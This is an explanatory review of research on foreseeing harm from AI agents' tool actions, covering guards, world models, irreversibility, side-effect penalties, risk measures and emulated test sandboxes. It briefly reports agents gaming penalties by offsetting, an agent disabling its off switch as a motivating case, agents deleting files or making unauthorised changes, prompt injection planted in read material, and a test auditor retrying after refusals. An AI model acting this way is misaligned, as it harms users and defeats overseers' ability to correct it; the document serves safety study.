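# Predicting the harmful consequences of an AI agent's actions before it acts

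## What does it mean for an agent to foresee harm before acting?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool, and uses the result to choose the next one. These tools can act on things such as email accounts, file systems and payment pages, so a bad choice can delete a folder or send a private letter to a stranger. Foreseeing harm means predicting, before the agent acts, what a proposed action would change and whether that change would do damage. Research on how to do this is new, and most of the evidence comes from 2026 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

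Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is complete or it needs a person's input. To discuss predicting harm, we also need to separate proposing an action from executing it. The agent observes, for example by reading a list of messages, and then proposes an action by writing a command. The software around the model executes the command. The agent then observes again, and what it reads joins the history from which it makes the next proposal. A language model only produces text, so a command to delete a file does nothing until the surrounding software runs it. The agent's harm has to be foreseen between proposal and execution, when the agent has settled on an action but the action has not yet changed anything.

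Often a person reviews an action before the agent takes it. For example, Anthropic's users can let the agent read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early agent that worked through a web browser, reports that across 607 test tasks the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. But Anthropic concedes that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to these requests. This has led to interest in automating the check with a guard, a component that examines each proposed action and can allow it, block it or send it back for revision.

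### A mailbox to tidy

Suppose an office asks an agent to tidy a shared mailbox. The agent can delete messages, forward them to the people who should handle them, and unsubscribe from mailing lists. Each of these actions is a sensible way to do the task, but each can also cause a side effect, which is a change the user did not ask for.

Deleting can lose data, for instance when the agent deletes everything older than five years, including the only copy of a signed lease. Forwarding can send a message to the wrong person, such as a staff complaint to an outside contractor whose name was on the thread. Even unsubscribing, which seems the most harmless, can cost money. If the supplier's list also carried payment reminders, the office may not realize it has missed a payment until it is charged a late fee.

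Developers already test for data loss, unwanted external messages and financial loss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on whether the models overwrite users' data, and on how reliably they ask for confirmation before financial transactions and high-stakes communication. Such tests address ordinary mistakes. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran it on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could reverse eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order, and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Three of these five involved email, though 100 prompts on one early model can't establish an error rate for today's agents. More recently, The Decoder reported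 that OpenAI had acknowledged "a handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files.

The severity of a harm depends partly on whether someone can reverse it. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unreasonable expense or effort. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the power to restore that state without another person's intervention. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

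A message in the trash folder meets all of these conditions while it remains there. Permanent deletion usually leaves no record to restore from, and if an administrator has a backup, the agent needs the administrator to restore it. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete*, the reference page for the Gmail command, warns that the operation "cannot be undone" and recommends the trash command instead. A backup doesn't help with forwarding, because the contractor still knows what the complaint said after the mailbox is restored.

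Some actions fall in between, because they can't be undone exactly but someone can make up for them at some loss. The office can rejoin the supplier's list, for example, but it still pays the late fee. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four kinds: those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for at some loss, and those with no remedy. It adds that once the agent has acted, a better planner or language model cannot make the action easier to undo. Only different tools can, such as an email system that holds outgoing messages for a while before sending them. If the tools stay the same, foresight can help only before the agent acts.

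### Why trial and error fails

Learning systems commonly find out what an action does by taking it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. These guarantees depend on the assumption that the agent can recover from any error, so that good performance later can make up for a poor start. They note that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

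They use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what happens without the assumption. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. If it avoids an action, it may miss the good one, but trying the action may trap it in the bad outcome. It learns which action is which only once the outcome can no longer be changed, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result. Some theorists avoid this difficulty by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current situation. By that measure, an agent stuck with low reward forever performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

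Plaut and colleagues assume an agent with no prior knowledge. The mailbox agent is better off, because its language model was trained on a great deal of text about email and probably has a fair idea of what "delete permanently" does. But it doesn't know the particulars of this mailbox, such as that the lease has no other copy or that the supplier's newsletter doubles as a payment reminder. If it learned these facts only from experience, it would have to cause a loss to learn each one. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Predicting the consequences of an action could also let the agent avoid the loss, provided the prediction is right.

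### The prediction step

A world model is whatever predicts the next state or observation from the current state and a proposed action. It can be a separate model, or simply the agent's own expectations. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, a study of how attackers can mislead world models, write the step as a function. In words:

predicted next observation = M(history, proposed action)

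M is the world model, and the history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A guard can evaluate M without executing the action, so it can call M separately for "move to trash", "delete permanently" and "leave alone", and compare the results.

M can also be applied repeatedly. Adding the proposed action and its predicted result to the history, then calling M on a further imagined action, produces a rollout, which is a sequence of imagined actions and predicted results. In the mailbox, a short rollout might begin with leaving the supplier's list, with a predicted result of a page that confirms the request, followed by archiving the supplier's old messages, with a predicted result of a shorter inbox. The horizon is how many steps ahead the prediction reaches. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts it in actions,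 with a horizon of one covering the proposed action, and tests horizons of up to six.

If we measure foresight in actions, we leave out harm that arrives after the last one. The agent may finish the job in twenty steps on Tuesday, and the late fee arrives six weeks later. A rollout of the agent's own steps ends before then, however accurate each step is. To predict the fee, the predictor has to reason about what happens in the office after the agent stops.

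A second gap lies between predicting an observation and predicting harm. According to Google's page, a successful permanent deletion returns an empty response. A world model could predict that response perfectly without indicating whether the deletion was harmful. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guard for agents that operate computers, makes a general distinction between predicting a state and predicting risk. To judge whether a predicted outcome is bad, a guard also needs safety rules, which are written constraints such as "never destroy the only copy of a signed document". Many papers call these rules policies.

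The source of predictions that takes the least computation is the agent's own reasoning. Before issuing a command, the model writes out what it expects to happen. This adds only a few sentences of text, but the misreading that led the model to propose a bad action can just as easily lead it to predict that the action is safe.

A separate predictive model can provide a second assessment of an agent's action. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes earlier systems for web agents that predict the outcome of a click in ordinary language, including one in which a language model scores the simulated outcomes. However, Zhao and colleagues used the same underlying language model for the agent and its predictor in their main comparison, so both could miss the same problems.

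The remaining option is to run the action in a copy of the system and observe the result. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on deployed AI systems, describes the isolated environments that make this possible, in which a tool can run without affecting the wider system. Running the deletion sweep in a copy of the mailbox shows exactly which messages it deletes, including the lease. The only remaining prediction is that the real mailbox will behave like the copy. But the copy covers only the office's own systems, so forwarding the complaint there shows the message being sent but not what the contractor does with it.

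### Testing before release, checking during work

One way developers use simulation is to find an agent's weaknesses before release. They run the agent through many artificial situations, count the bad outcomes, and fix the weaknesses they find. These tests can run in a real sandbox, which is an isolated copy of a system where the agent's actions really run, or in an emulated sandbox, where a language model makes up the tools' responses and no real tool runs. To test GPT-5.6, OpenAI placed users' changes and data where the model could overwrite them during a task, then scored whether it avoided doing so. The flagship version scored 0.83 for avoidance alone and 0.44 when it also had to complete the task correctly.

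The other use is to check a single action during real work. Imgrund and colleagues describe this for an agent that types commands into a terminal. The agent first passes its command to the world model, reads the predicted output, and then decides whether to run the command on the real machine.

These uses require different kinds of accuracy. A test before release can tolerate individual errors if its overall results are accurate. OpenAI also forecasts how a new model will behave by taking past ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write the final reply. Using this method, it estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6's flagship version would violate its harassment policy, and it puts the simulation's median error at a factor of 1.2. That is accurate enough to decide whether a model is ready, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular reply should be sent. Similarly,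 an invented inbox with believable messages is good enough for a test, but a check during work has to be right about the actual inbox, including the lease, before the command runs.

### Reactive and predictive guards

Chen and colleagues call a guard reactive if it judges an action from the current state and the action alone, and predictive if it first forecasts the action's consequences and then judges those. They illustrate the difference with an example that they say comes from a real case. A user asks an agent to set up Python, a programming language, for a software project. The careful way is to create a virtual environment, a Python installation that only that project uses. The project's requirements don't mention one, so the agent changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses, and the project's code then runs.

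At that moment the change looks like a harmless upgrade that fixes an immediate problem, and Chen and colleagues expect that a reactive guard would probably allow it. But package managers (the programs that install other software) and critical services depended on the old version, so they later break, and repair can mean reinstalling the system. SafePred, the guard that Chen and colleagues built, uses a language model as its world model to forecast such delayed damage before the agent acts. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents another predictive guard, makes the same distinction and counts most existing guards for agents as reactive.

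The line between reactive and predictive guards is blurrier than the definitions suggest. A reactive guard with the rule "never change the system's Python version" stops the agent without forecasting anything, because whoever wrote the rule did the forecasting in advance. And a language model can hardly label an action safe or unsafe without some notion of what the action leads to. Explicit prediction can catch harms for which nobody thought to write a specific rule. However, *DreamGuard* notes that look-ahead by a language model can add substantial overhead to each action. In the shared mailbox, a guard that predicts before every step incurs that overhead for each old newsletter as well as for the lease.

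## What counts as harm, and how should predicted harm change the choice of plan?

An agent can correctly predict the result of an action without knowing whether the action is harmful. Deleting an old newsletter changes a mailbox in almost the same way as deleting a signed lease, but the harm depends on what the office needs the message for.

An agent can also complete its task and still cause harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, and counted "collateral damage", meaning changes the user had not authorised, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting an unintended recipient. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change. On tasks built around an ambiguous request, 38.8% of all runs made one, against an average of 8.4% on the other tasks. Many of these changes probably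 happened because the models misjudged what the user had permitted, rather than what the tools would do.

Even complete statistics about good and bad outcomes can fail to show how much harm an action does. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but about 10% of those given the second are killed by it when they would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm as how much worse off a person is than if the agent had taken some default action. This is one of several definitions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) separates accounts based on what the action caused from accounts based on what would have happened without it, and offers its own definition.

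A guard can check a predicted outcome against written safety rules or measure how much the action would reduce the options available afterwards.

### Checking the outcome against written rules

In SafePred, a guard that Chen and colleagues built, a language model extracts rules from an organisation's safety documents, merges duplicates, and adds a general rule against drifting from the user's goal. The world model then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break and explains each violation. A fixed function turns that list into a risk score.

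People can read such rules, argue about them and amend them. The rule against destroying the only copy of a signed document protects the lease if the prediction includes the fact that no other copy exists.

But rules can fail even when the prediction is right. Two rules may conflict, which *VEPA* (2026) defines as giving opposite decisions on at least one event that both cover. For example, an office might have one rule to keep every signed contract and another to erase personal data after five years. An old lease containing personal data would fall under both. Rules can also be ambiguous. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines cases where a competent agent could justify more than one action under a written policy, but the benchmark accepts only one as correct. These ambiguities lowered agents' scores on airline tasks but not on retail tasks. The proposed explanation is that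 ambiguity lowers scores only where the rules are too complex for the tools to enforce.

Turning the rules into code makes decisions consistent, but not necessarily correct. *ToolGuardian* (2026) presents a rule engine for agents' tools and notes that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete tool description still produces a wrong decision. A language model can instead interpret rules written in ordinary language, but current models do this unreliably. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and 5 specialised guard models, and found them weakest where one rule depends on another or where the policy introduces its own concepts. Evaluating each rule separately helped. The tests used conversations about topics such as fraud and privacy, so it's unclear how well these results apply to file deletions.

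Some rules are also mathematically impossible to enforce perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Many useful rules meet this condition. For example, a guard can enforce "Never email an address outside the company" by checking the address. But no algorithm can decide for every possible script whether it would ever delete a file, so a guard enforcing a rule against deleting files must sometimes block a harmless script or pass a harmful one.

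For the mailbox, it probably matters more that rules cover only the harms somebody thought of. Few people would write a rule about the supplier's newsletter.

### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

An older line of research tried to define side effects without listing them. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

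total reward = task reward − β · d(s; b)

Here s is the state after the action, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s falls short of b, and β is the weight given to the penalty. A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back from s to b. But every irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one.

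Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach, not only the baseline. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any strategy achieves

N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ equals 1, R is simply the probability of ever arriving. If γ is smaller, slow journeys count for less. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y in the set of states S:

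d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

A mailbox with two messages, each of which can be in the inbox, in the trash or permanently deleted, has nine possible states. With γ equal to 1 and both messages in the inbox, the agent can reach all nine. Moving a message to the trash leaves all nine reachable, so the penalty is zero. Permanently deleting one message leaves three reachable states, for a penalty of 6/9. Permanently deleting both leaves one, for a penalty of 8/9.

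The measure distinguishes reversible steps from irreversible ones, and larger losses from smaller ones. But the first deletion accounts for most of the penalty, and in a bigger mailbox the thousandth would add almost nothing. The penalty is also the same whether the deleted message is the lease or the newsletter.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals other than its task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could still expect to collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

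penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is now the reward for the task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The scale is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty comparable across situations. The idea is that an action that wrecks the agent's ability to pursue many unrelated goals probably also wrecks its ability to pursue whatever goal the designer intended.

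The penalty takes absolute values, so it also applies to actions that make the agent more able. Turner and colleagues were thinking of shutdown. An agent that disables its off switch can go on collecting every kind of reward, so a penalty on decreases alone would not penalize this.

They tested this in five gridworlds, small grids where the agent moves one square at a time. With randomly generated auxiliary rewards, the full method achieved the best outcome in all five, while relative reachability failed in two. In the world where they varied the number of random rewards, five were enough. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later used a single random reward in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that the agent completed its task while avoiding many side effects. The gridworld agents that passed every test planned nine steps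 ahead with perfect models of their world, which no mailbox agent has.

### Why the baseline matters

These penalties all depend on the baseline b. A natural choice is the agent's starting state, but this baseline also penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. In a gridworld from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline took the dish off the belt. A mailbox agent with the same baseline would have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting her own messages.

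The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline causes a different problem when the task is to save something. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. With discounted reachability, agents lifted the vase off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

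The stepwise inaction baseline compares the outcome of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The penalty then counts each action once, and the agent no longer gains by undoing its own work. Both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided interference and offsetting with this baseline.

However, directly comparing the two states misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. A method can correct this by predicting what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing further, then comparing the predictions. The accuracy of the penalty is then limited by the accuracy of the world model.

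*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that this remedy doesn't cover. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the forward prediction includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalised. Once it is outside, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent has nothing to gain by closing the door. The paper recommends comparing with inaction from the beginning after all. In its version, the agent is rewarded for being able to complete a possible future task only to the extent that an agent that had done nothing could also complete it.

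That brings offsetting back. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the problem as unsolved. People want the agent to offset its effects by closing the door, but not by putting the vase back on the belt, because the point of the task was to save the vase. None of these baselines can distinguish an effect that was only a step toward the goal from one the task was meant to have.

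Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. Lindner and colleagues want it to be safe, and point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. If the baseline is a crash, almost any other damage looks acceptable. Doing nothing is usually harmless for an agent managing a mailbox, but not if it is halfway through moving the archive to a new server.

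### Where impact measures fall short

A penalty for side effects also needs to reflect how bad each effect is, and a better baseline wouldn't help with that. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Penalizing an email agent for irreversible actions has the same problem, because forwarding a staff complaint to the contractor is as irreversible as forwarding him the lunch menu. A designer could add an auxiliary reward for keeping complaints confidential, but would have to think of complaints in advance, as with written rules.

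Whose options are counted also matters. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task reward as based on the agent's own ability to complete tasks. An agent that leaves the supplier's mailing list can still sort mail as well as before, so this reward would not reflect the late fee the office pays.

The weight on the penalty is hard to set. A designer might start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage. They also note that better prediction can push an agent towards doing nothing. Where small actions have far-reaching consequences, an agent that foresees more of them predicts more deviation from the baseline, which increases the penalty for acting.

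It is also unclear how to compute these measures for an agent built on a language model. The exact form of relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues admit is intractable beyond gridworlds. An agent working in a real mailbox has no list of possible states to compare. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly considered the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them. It does mention one guard, POLAR, that blocks calls whose actions are hard to reverse. This applies the simplest part of the idea without the mathematics.

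### Weighing gain against expected loss

Even if a guard can estimate how likely harm is and how much it would cost, the agent still has to choose a plan. Suppose it has three plans for the old mail. Deleting everything directly saves the office $50 worth of work, with a 1% chance of destroying something at a cost of $20,000. Archiving first is slower and gains $40, with a 0.1% chance of the same loss. Asking the user which messages to keep gains $30 and carries no risk, assuming the user reads the question.

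The standard method subtracts the expected loss, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size:

- Delete directly: 50 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −150
- Archive first: 40 − 0.001 × 20,000 = 20
- Ask the user: 30 − 0 = 30

Asking wins, and the plan with the largest gain comes last.

If the guard wrongly estimates the 1% at 0.05%, perhaps because it assumes that the lease has a second copy, direct deletion scores 50 − 10 = 40 and gets the highest score, although its true value is still −150. The choice changes to direct deletion when the estimate drops below 0.1%. The guard therefore has to be wrong by a factor of more than ten, but it would take hundreds of comparable deletions to tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance.

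The table sets out the figures, with a last column for a measure of the worst cases.

| Plan | Gain | Chance of loss | Net value | Average loss in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete directly | $50 | 1% | −$150 | $20,000 |
| Delete directly, misjudged | $50 | 0.05% | $40 | $1,000 |
| Archive first | $40 | 0.1% | $20 | $2,000 |
| Ask the user | $30 | 0% | $30 | $0 |

Another weakness of expected loss, besides its dependence on the estimate, is that it treats a certain loss of $200 and a 1% chance of losing $20,000 as equally bad. A small office may be able to absorb a $200 loss but not a $20,000 one. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, object that the average loss can stay small even when the rare loss is enormous.

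Richens and colleagues raise a different objection, that an agent maximising expected value will accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. They propose subtracting the harm a second time, multiplied by a weight λ, where harm means the loss relative to the default action. In the mailbox example, if the default is to leave everything alone, a λ slightly above 1 is enough to make asking score higher than even the misjudged deletion. Avoiding harm can also mean giving up little benefit. In their model of a psychiatric drug, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

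### Capping the probability of harm

A cap rules out any plan whose chance of harm exceeds a limit, and the agent then chooses the remaining plan with the largest gain. With correct estimates, a cap of 0.2% rules out direct deletion. The agent then chooses archiving for its $40 gain, even though asking the user has a higher net value, because it ignores any risk below the cap, including archiving's 0.1%. If the agent ranks the remaining plans by net value instead, it asks the user.

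With the wrong estimate of 0.05%, direct deletion passes the cap and ranks first under either ranking method. The cap doesn't prevent this because it relies on the same wrong estimate. When the agent ranks by gain, a smaller error is enough to make the cap fail than to make net value fail. With the cap, the agent chooses deletion once the estimate falls from 1% to 0.2%, whereas with net value it still chooses to ask until the estimate falls below 0.1%.

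A cap also ignores the size of the loss, so it would block an action with a 1% chance of misfiling a newsletter but allow one with a 0.1% chance of wiping every mailbox in the company. Capping the risk of each action also doesn't cap the risk of a whole run. If every action carries an independent 0.2% risk, the chance of at least one loss passes 50% after about 350 actions, which an agent could easily take while tidying a large mailbox.

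### Looking at the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes the average over the worst outcomes only. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies it to whole agent runs: each run gets a loss, and CVaR is the expected loss in the tail of the distribution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the mirror image for a reward Z, where low values are bad:

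VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which the probability of Z ≤ z is at least α

CVaR_α(Z) = the average of Z over the cases where Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)

The value at risk (VaR) is the loss at which the worst share α of outcomes begins. The second formula works as written when outcomes are spread smoothly. When there are only two possible outcomes, as in the mailbox example, the average must cover exactly the worst share α. For a loss of size L with probability p, that gives L × p/α, or L if p is larger than α. The last column of the table uses α = 1%.

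Minimising CVaR alone favours asking whenever asking carries no risk, as here, however little it gains. If the office instead chooses the plan with the largest gain among those with a CVaR below a limit, say $1,500, correct estimates lead it to ask. With the wrong estimate, direct deletion has a CVaR of $1,000 and is allowed, while archiving, at $2,000, is ruled out. The choice of α also matters. At an α of 0.1%, direct deletion and archiving both have a CVaR of $20,000, even though one fails ten times as often as the other.

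CVaR shares a defect that Richens and colleagues found in another form of risk aversion, penalising variance. In their example, Alice has invested $80, with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her the $80 back. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the free $10, and with a strong enough penalty it cancels the investment. An assistant that maximises CVaR over the worst 5% of cases would also cancel, because those cases average a loss of about $96 even with the extra $10. Both assistants treat the market's risk as if they had caused it, which is the same mistake as taking the sushi off the belt.

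*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that CVaR is tractable for a single decision, but that the usual way of solving a sequence of decisions, working out the best choice at each step from the best choices after it, breaks down for CVaR. Planners can instead apply CVaR to each step separately, as *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) does. That paper notes that this may underestimate the risk of the whole run when the costs of different steps are strongly correlated. The mailbox example has this problem, because an agent that has misunderstood which messages are old will probably be wrong about all of them.

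Pan and colleagues set a single risk budget for the whole run. For each proposed action, their system samples several possible outputs, scores how unsafe each one is, and averages the worst scores, giving the highest the most weight. It then compares this average with the budget left by earlier steps, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones. In tests on Llama 3 70B, an open language model, attackers planted instructions in material the model read. The system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.5% to 13.95%, while the next best defence cut it to 34.5%.

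However, these attacks succeed nearly half the time, so this result is weak evidence about one-in-a-thousand accidents. Sampling is poorly suited to predicting such rare accidents. If an action has a 1% chance of disaster and a guard samples 20 possible outcomes, there is about an 82% chance that none of them includes the disaster, in which case the worst outcomes in its estimate look harmless.

### Filtering before ranking

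The probability cap is one case of a more general procedure, in which a guard removes every plan that fails a threshold and the agent then chooses the most useful plan left. The threshold can apply to any score, such as the expected loss, the CVaR, or the number of broken rules, and SafePred applies one to its own risk score. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice language models give in industrial settings, uses a strict version. It doesn't rank a proposal that fails even one safety gate, so strong performance elsewhere can't make up for the failure.

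Rejecting every plan whose predicted harm exceeds a threshold protects against an agent choosing a disastrous plan because the expected gain looks large. However, it treats a plan just below the threshold as safe even though a slightly riskier one is forbidden. Since riskier plans are often more useful, maximising usefulness tends to select plans close to the threshold. If the threshold rules out every plan, the agent needs a fallback, such as asking what to do.

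Using a written rule as the filter changes the result in the mailbox example. The rule "no permanent deletion without a copy" blocks direct deletion whether the guard estimates the chance of loss at 1% or 0.05%, because it doesn't use the estimate. The agent archives first or asks. It also has to copy every old newsletter, so protecting one lease means taking this precaution with thousands of messages.

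## How can a language model stand in for real tools to find an agent's risks?

Developers can test an agent in an emulated sandbox before release to find mistakes that no written rule covers. A language model generates the tools' replies, so the agent can make a simulated payment without access to a real bank.

An early example is ToolEmu, a 2023 framework that several later systems build on. Even the safest agent in ToolEmu's tests made tool-related errors 23.9% of the time, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a review of 40 benchmarks.

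### From scenario to verdict

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind in detail. Each test begins with a scenario that sets out the background, the user's goal, the agent's role and the tools. Each tool has a short description, a list of arguments and a reply format. Zhou and colleagues wrote 21 of the 132 scenarios. They had a language model adapt the other 111 from earlier datasets, then checked each one and adjusted it where necessary. Every scenario also has a checklist of safe and risky outcomes that only the judge sees.

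A language model plays the user. The agent can't see the user's goal, so it has to find out what the user wants by talking, as it would in an office. When it calls a tool, the surrounding software passes the call to another language model, the emulator, which writes the reply. In words:

invented reply = E(tool description, arguments, history, scenario notes)

E is a world model that predicts the result of an action, and the agent receives that prediction as if the action had run. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) gives an example of a model writing realistic replies without access to the real system, based on the history, the tool specifications, a sample run and the required format.

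When the run ends, the judge, which is also a language model, reads the whole transcript. It scores the run for harm and for whether the agent achieved its goal. An agent that refused every task would do well on the first score and badly on the second.

Suppose an office asks an agent to "pay the paper supplier's bill". The agent can search messages, read a message and send a bank transfer. The emulator also has scenario notes that the agent can't see. In these notes, the supplier sent one bill and later a reminder, and transfers can't be reversed. The checklist marks paying the same bill twice as risky and asking about the reminder as safe.

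The agent searches for the supplier's name, and the emulator invents two messages, dated a week apart. The first contains an invoice for $480. The second asks for "the outstanding $480" and gives no invoice number. The agent sends $480 twice, and the emulator invents a confirmation each time. The agent then tells the user that it has paid both bills. The judge checks the transcript against the checklist, finds the double payment and marks the run as harmful, although the agent did pay the supplier. The test moves no real money, and nobody has to build a mail server or a bank to run it.

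### Steering a test towards rare conditions

Most bills don't come with an ambiguous reminder. If one payment task in 2,000 includes one, a test of 1,000 ordinary tasks has about a 61% chance of containing none. An emulator can produce such a reminder in every run, because the author only has to write it into the notes.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which uses ToolEmu for its experiments, explains how the framework automates the search for an agent's risks. In each test case, the user's instructions are well meant but leave something out. The test case records what is missing and which actions would be risky, and an "adversarial" emulator uses this record to create situations in which the agent is more likely to fail.

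Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source testing tool, also steers the test while it runs. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a few sentences that describe a situation and what to look for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a financial adviser's files reveal that the system will soon favour high-risk investments to raise fees. A language model called the auditor then generates the instructions to the tested model, the user's messages, the tools and their replies. If the tested model refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

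Steering changes what a failure rate means. The chance of harm in ordinary use is a sum over all the conditions an agent might meet:

chance of harm = Σ (chance of the condition × chance of harm under that condition)

If the agent pays twice in 40% of the runs with an ambiguous reminder, and such reminders appear in one task in 2,000, they add one double payment per 5,000 tasks. The emulated test estimates the 40% but not the 1 in 2,000. For a similar reason, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the announcement of the tool's second version, advises comparing models with each other rather than treating their scores as absolute rates. The scores depend on how many of the seeds could provoke a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

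Steering takes little work because the dangerous condition exists only as text. To create it with real software, a developer would have to install a mail server, fill it with messages, connect a payment system with test accounts, and reset everything after each run. Emulation also covers tools that researchers can't get. Zhou and colleagues mention traffic control systems, which have no interface for an agent to call.

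The time that emulation saves is hard to measure. Anthropic reports using Petri to recreate an evaluation in about 15 minutes, when building it by hand had taken more than an afternoon. But that evaluation tested how far models depend on their written reasoning when they answer true-or-false questions. It didn't need an invented mailbox, and the researchers already knew what they wanted. Emulation also requires an extra language model call each time the agent uses a tool.

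Some test designers write the tools' replies in advance instead. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes a sandbox with 53 general-purpose tools, such as web search and a terminal. For each task, the sandbox loads stored data and picks the reply that matches the agent's query. This makes runs easier to repeat, but an agent that does something unexpected may make a query that has no stored reply.

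### Results from emulated tests

Zhou and colleagues ran more than 8,000 simulations in seven fields, including healthcare and finance, and found safety risks in 62% of cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and many of the simulated users were trying to cause harm, so the figure doesn't estimate the risk from today's agents doing office work. Other results are more relevant to accidents. Agents that used their tools more efficiently tended to cause fewer risks (a correlation of −0.31). In one run, an agent failed to use a heart-rate monitor correctly and missed an athlete's abnormal reading. Well-meaning users also made some runs safer by supplying missing facts when the agent asked.

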